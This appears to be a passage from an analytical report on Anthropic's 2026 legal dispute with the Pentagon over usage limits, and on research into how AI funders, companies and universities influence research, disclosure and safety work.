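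Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defense contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

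A court victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Neither court has said that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic.

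The government never entirely stopped dealing with Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model. The NSA later reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

### What the other companies accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It published some of the agreement's wording and added to it a few days later, after criticism from the public and its own staff. Sam Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The terms for Google and xAI come from press reports, by The Information in April and Axios in February.

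| Company | What the Pentagon may do | Limits in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused) | All lawful uses, except two | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, and no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a person |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model should not be used for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google has no veto |
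| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons depends on law and on the Pentagon's own policy. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could change it without asking OpenAI. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

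That was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve staff with security clearances. If the agreement works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a forbidden use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. A weaker promise that the company can enforce may restrain the military more than a strict one it can't enforce. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's safeguards have ever stopped anything, because the work is classified.

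### Staff, investors and the threat of lost business

Employees had much less effect in 2026 than in 2018. Workers from OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in both courts, in their personal capacities. Hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai in April to refuse classified work, but Google reportedly signed its agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, resigned over the company's deal. Staff pressure did help improve OpenAI's wording on surveillance. At Anthropic, management agreed with the staff who wanted the limits, so it could refuse without risking a revolt.

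The Pentagon's strongest leverage over Anthropic was the harm it could do to the company's other business. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the label. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

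Hegseth's order also threatened Anthropic's investors. Anthropic's court papers list Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, and both also sell computing services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott. Several investment groups, including the Omidyar Network, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Investors therefore did not force Anthropic to give in, but a smaller company without Anthropic's other customers might have had to give in before a court ruled.

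### Who should set the limits

The case for the government starts with accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules, an officer might have to remember which uses each one forbade, and the next supplier might object to something that most voters support. Katsas wrote that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts may review such decisions and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

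Anthropic's supporters can reply that a seller with these terms has no veto, because the Pentagon can buy from somebody else, as it did. By refusing, the company also told the public that a leading developer considered its own model unfit for autonomous weapons, which Congress and voters had good reason to know. Such a warning matters more when the law is out of date, because "all lawful uses" provides little protection if no law yet covers what AI has made possible.

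The Pentagon should have the final say over how it uses what it buys, and a company should be able to refuse a sale and explain why in public. These positions are compatible as long as the government responds to a refusal by choosing another supplier. The measures of February 27 went much further, and other suppliers will have noticed. A company that discovers a serious fault in a model it sells to the military now has a reason to report it quietly or not at all.

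Accountability to voters would also be a better argument if elected representatives had set the limits, but Hegseth set the "all lawful uses" rule in a memo, and the Pentagon wrote its own policy on autonomous weapons. Congress could write both of Anthropic's bans into law, or reject them, and its decision would bind every supplier. It could also have the Pentagon's inspector general check how the military uses these models, since neither the companies nor outside evaluators can see how they are used in most classified work.

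## What has been measured about funding and research behavior

The fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon attracted attention partly because it was unusual. Studies of what funders and researchers normally do have counted papers, sponsors and funding statements, sometimes thousands of them. These counts mostly measure what researchers study, cite and disclose. None directly measures how carefully a funder handled a dangerous result.

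### Who pays for AI papers

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed the funding statements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, authors credited large technology companies with funding 10% of the papers and public or nonprofit bodies with funding 51%. The other 39% named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

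These figures understate company money, because company employees have little reason to list their salaries in a paper's funding acknowledgments. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) gives a much higher figure, based on where authors worked as well as who funded them. Among its 100 annotated machine-learning papers, the share with company ties nearly doubled in ten years, to 79% in 2018 and 2019. But these were some of the most cited papers in the field, so they probably overstate how many ordinary papers have company ties.

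In 71% of the same papers, the authors mentioned no societal need or impact. This is relevant to the first test of careful handling, whether anyone noticed a risk before the result spread. The figure is discouraging, but it isn't broken down by funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues put military agencies, civilian science agencies and charities in one group, so their figures can't be used to compare DARPA with the National Science Foundation. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) counts military money separately. Of 91 papers on attacking machine-learning systems, 60 had government funding, 32 had military funding and 28 had company funding, and many had more than one source. Much red-teaming is based on this research, so these figures are relevant to the second test, whether anyone attacked the system. They suggest that the military pays for many of the methods, but they don't show whether anyone used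 those methods on a particular model before its release.

### What companies and universities publish about safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies and universities more directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

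By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Using the study's adjusted totals instead would make the shares about 20% and 14%, so the companies' share is higher either way. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people use a model. They found such words in about 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The percentages below are shares of all generative AI papers from each group, which numbered 3,578 for universities and 1,527 for companies after adjustment for authorship.

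| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
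| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Nearly all of the universities' lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities have medical and business schools, so this may partly reflect who works there. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, which makes sense because customers complain about wrong answers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks after release, but by this measure universities neglect them nearly as much.

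Their complaint about companies is stronger because companies have better access to the evidence. A company can see what millions of people ask its model and how the model replies, while a professor usually has to rely on leaked or donated conversations. When companies publish little about these risks, outsiders can't easily make up for it. This is relevant to the fourth test, warning people who could protect themselves, and the fifth, independent checking.

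The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of its own study, makes the result sound worse than it is. It assigns 96% of the companies' "safety" output to the period before release, but the remaining 4% is a share of all their generative AI papers, many of which had nothing to do with safety.

Counting papers also misses most of what companies do about safety. A company that monitored its model closely but published nothing about it would score zero. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies describe much of their red-teaming, so the study provides little evidence about the second test.

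The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which fits the reports of stricter publication rules there. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, so something else was probably involved, perhaps a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

Three philanthropies paid for the study: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Omidyar Network later backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but the study's results don't seem to favor Anthropic.

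### Company money that papers leave out

Readers can take a conflict of interest into account only if they know about it, so disclosure matters for the fifth test. In their 2025 essay on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 people whom Meta's research blog named as recipients of its grants or fellowships. They searched a database and found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged money from Meta.

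This comparison is suggestive at best because one figure is a count of people and the other is a count of papers, and a funded researcher might publish ten papers or none. Some acknowledgments may also be missing from the database.

In a much more careful follow-up study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

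They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of one from only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the set, 34% had ties to one of the companies, and the published papers disclosed none of them.

The true figures may be higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the editors' own CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less certain because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

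The study defines a tie broadly. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee would count as having a tie, even if the new paper concerned only X. This definition is reasonable for disclosure but is a poor measure of influence. The study also covers social media, not AI, though three of the four companies are major AI developers. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) had already found too little disclosure in machine learning. NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts that year.

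Company ties were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers toward blaming users, or supported people who already studied users. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one the public learns less about the platforms.

Statistical choices can also favor a company without anyone faking a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Meta study of well-being that accepted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. In a separate collaboration on the 2020 US election, researchers found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Chance would produce a result like that 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers did not count the corrected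 result as significant, though it would have met the well-being study's 10% standard. The correction was good practice, so any fault lies in using a weaker standard for results that favor the company.

### One researcher with two employers

Company and university papers are hard to compare because companies and universities hire different people. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for the rest. In *I, Google*, a draft paper from Harvard Business School, Yue (2023) asks how much of that gap comes from the company and how much from the people it hires.

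Yue studied 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time and had written 77,847 papers. Comparing what the same person published with a university team and with a company team reduced the company papers' citation advantage from about 200% to between 12% and 44%, depending on the method. Most of the original gap therefore came from companies hiring strong researchers.

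The companies also affected the choice of subject. The same researchers worked more on computer science, engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. Yue explains both results as a trade in which a company offers data, engineers and computing power but expects research that is useful to it.

This design is better than comparing institutions, but researchers still choose which ideas to take to which team. Someone with an expensive idea would naturally take it to the company, and expensive projects may earn more citations whoever pays for them. Researchers with two jobs may also differ from those with one.

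Yue's results suggest that a raw comparison of funders could be misleading. If hiring explains most of the gap in citations, it might also explain much of a gap in openness or caution. The results don't bear directly on any of the five tests, since a careless paper can receive thousands of citations.

### Defense money and surveillance

A 2025 *Nature* study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced computer-vision research into patents. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the study covered more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people.

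The field grew rapidly over the same period, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers doesn't mean a larger share led to surveillance. A patent also doesn't show that anyone built the system or that the paper's authors expected it.

The study is most useful for the first test, because it suggests that researchers could have foreseen the use. Kalluri and colleagues also found that researchers tended to obscure that use, for instance by calling people "objects". That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because "object" is the field's ordinary word for anything a program detects.

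Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied the companies and research institutes that sponsored three leading computer-vision conferences from 2004 to 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, the wider web and six databases of arms and surveillance suppliers. Of 469 sponsors, 44% had a connection to military or surveillance uses, and about 30% of those did not publicly disclose that connection.

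This helps with the fifth test because it shows who has a presence at these conferences and how much they reveal. It is less informative about the research. A large company can count as connected because of one defense contract, even though its sponsorship may pay for a recruiting booth. The method also favors secretive companies, since a company that hides its military work well enough is counted as having no known ties.

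For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) built a searchable collection of 7,187 documents from US defense funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, then read selected calls closely. They found military purposes throughout the calls for basic research. In one call addressed to historically Black colleges and universities, the Army suggested that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery. A fellowship for "blue sky" research still required a connection to long-term national security.

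Under the Pentagon's publication rules, basic research is normally open, but researchers who are free to publish everything may still be working on a subject that the military chose. Widder and colleagues did not try to measure how common such language was, and a funding call can't show what researchers later did with the money.

Few studies directly compare papers with and without defense funding. Raman, Sarin and Wei attempted such a comparison in *Funding Sources and Values of NLP Research*, written for a Stanford course. They used AI models to identify who funded each of 1,000 papers on language processing and which values its authors expressed, such as novelty, performance and fairness. These values were nearly the same whether the funders were defense agencies, civilian agencies, companies or foundations.

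This is weak evidence. When the students tested their method on papers that other researchers had labeled, it wrongly found novelty in every paper that lacked it. A method that gives almost every paper the same label will make all funders look alike. The students also checked the funding labels on only 30 papers. Even perfect labels would not measure caution, because none of these values is the same as caution.

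### Transparency and safety scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on what they publish about their data, computing power, models and how the models are used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so some of the decline may not reflect greater secrecy.

The transparency index mainly concerns the fifth test. It can't be used to judge the third, whether a company withheld no more than the danger required, because companies lose points for withholding something even when they have a good reason.

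In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three companies sell products, so commercial funding alone doesn't determine how much a developer discloses. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers who use chatbots or image generators.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligent AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Expert reviewers grade companies on matters such as risk assessments, outside testing and plans for controlling advanced models, so the grades are relevant to the second and fifth tests. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+. A company can improve its grade by publishing a plan, whether or not it later follows the plan.

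Both organizations have funders with interests in AI. Stanford's index comes from a center within the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which accepts money from technology companies and philanthropists. Much of the Future of Life Institute's money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, invested early in Anthropic. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and both groups publish enough of their evidence for a skeptical reader to check it. Neither index grades DARPA or universities, so neither can be used to compare types of funder.

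### Why a difference between funders may mislead

Suppose researchers withhold 40% of results on dangerous subjects and 5% of results on harmless ones, regardless of who funds them. A defense agency spends half its money on dangerous subjects, and a civilian agency spends a tenth. Researchers funded by the defense agency will withhold 22.5% of their results, and those funded by the civilian agency 8.5%. The defense agency will look more than two and a half times as secretive, even though neither funder has changed anyone's behavior.

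Sorting papers by subject would help only if the categories were narrow enough, because "computer security" includes both repairing a flaw and exploiting it. Researchers also choose their funders. A professor who worries about misuse may avoid military money, so military-funded researchers could differ from others in caution even before their funding began.

It's often unclear who funded a piece of research. Many of the papers in *Adversarial for Good?* had several funders. *Spurring Science*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that companies played an outsized role in US government grants for AI research between 2017 and 2023, so government money may pay for work inside a company.

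For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They found that national funders and universities rewarded researchers for finding industry partners, and that some academics had adjusted their research in response. A paper that credits only a public grant may therefore still reflect a company's interests.

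The most serious problem is that these collections leave out the results a funder keeps secret. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense ST Publication Collaborations* describes published defense research as a "sliver" of what the Pentagon pays for. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* likewise warns that published papers leave out classified work and unpublished company research. If a funder kept every dangerous result secret, its published papers would all be harmless, and an outsider might conclude that its researchers had never faced a difficult decision.

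### A study that could separate the funder from the topic

A better study would begin with projects instead of papers. Defense agencies, civilian agencies and companies would list their AI projects at the start, so that the study would include projects they never published. Experts would read short descriptions with the funder's name removed and rate how much harm the results could do. Two years later, other reviewers would apply the five tests to each project.

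The analysis would compare projects with similar capabilities, dates and danger ratings. Ideally, many would come from people with more than one funder, such as a professor with grants from both DARPA and the National Science Foundation. This is Yue's method, but measuring precautions instead of citations. Comparing projects by the same person would remove the effect of that person's general habits, although professors could still take their riskier ideas to one agency.

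A funder could test its own rules with a randomized experiment, even though no one can randomly assign researchers to a funder such as DARPA. For example, it could require a randomly chosen half of its new grantees to assess possible misuse before releasing code. Because the choice was random, a large difference between the two groups would probably be an effect of the requirement. This would show whether a particular rule works, which may be more useful than knowing whether one kind of funder is better.

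The trial would have to be fairly large. The review of AI hacking research found only seven concrete countermeasures in 54 papers, a rate of about 13%. If a misuse assessment raised that rate to 23%, the trial would need about 230 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. A single agency might need several years to fund that many suitable projects, so more than one agency would probably have to take part.

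For classified projects, reviewers with clearances could fill in the same forms and publish only the totals. An outside evaluator could do the same inside a company, under an agreement that protected trade secrets. The totals would have to combine enough projects that nobody could work out any single project's findings.

Relying on volunteers would weaken even this study, because a company that expected to look careless could decline to take part. A government could require its own agencies and grant recipients to participate, but it would need a new law to compel a company that paid for its own research. Serious accidents are also rare, so the study would mostly measure precautions, and researchers would still have to find out which ones prevent harm.
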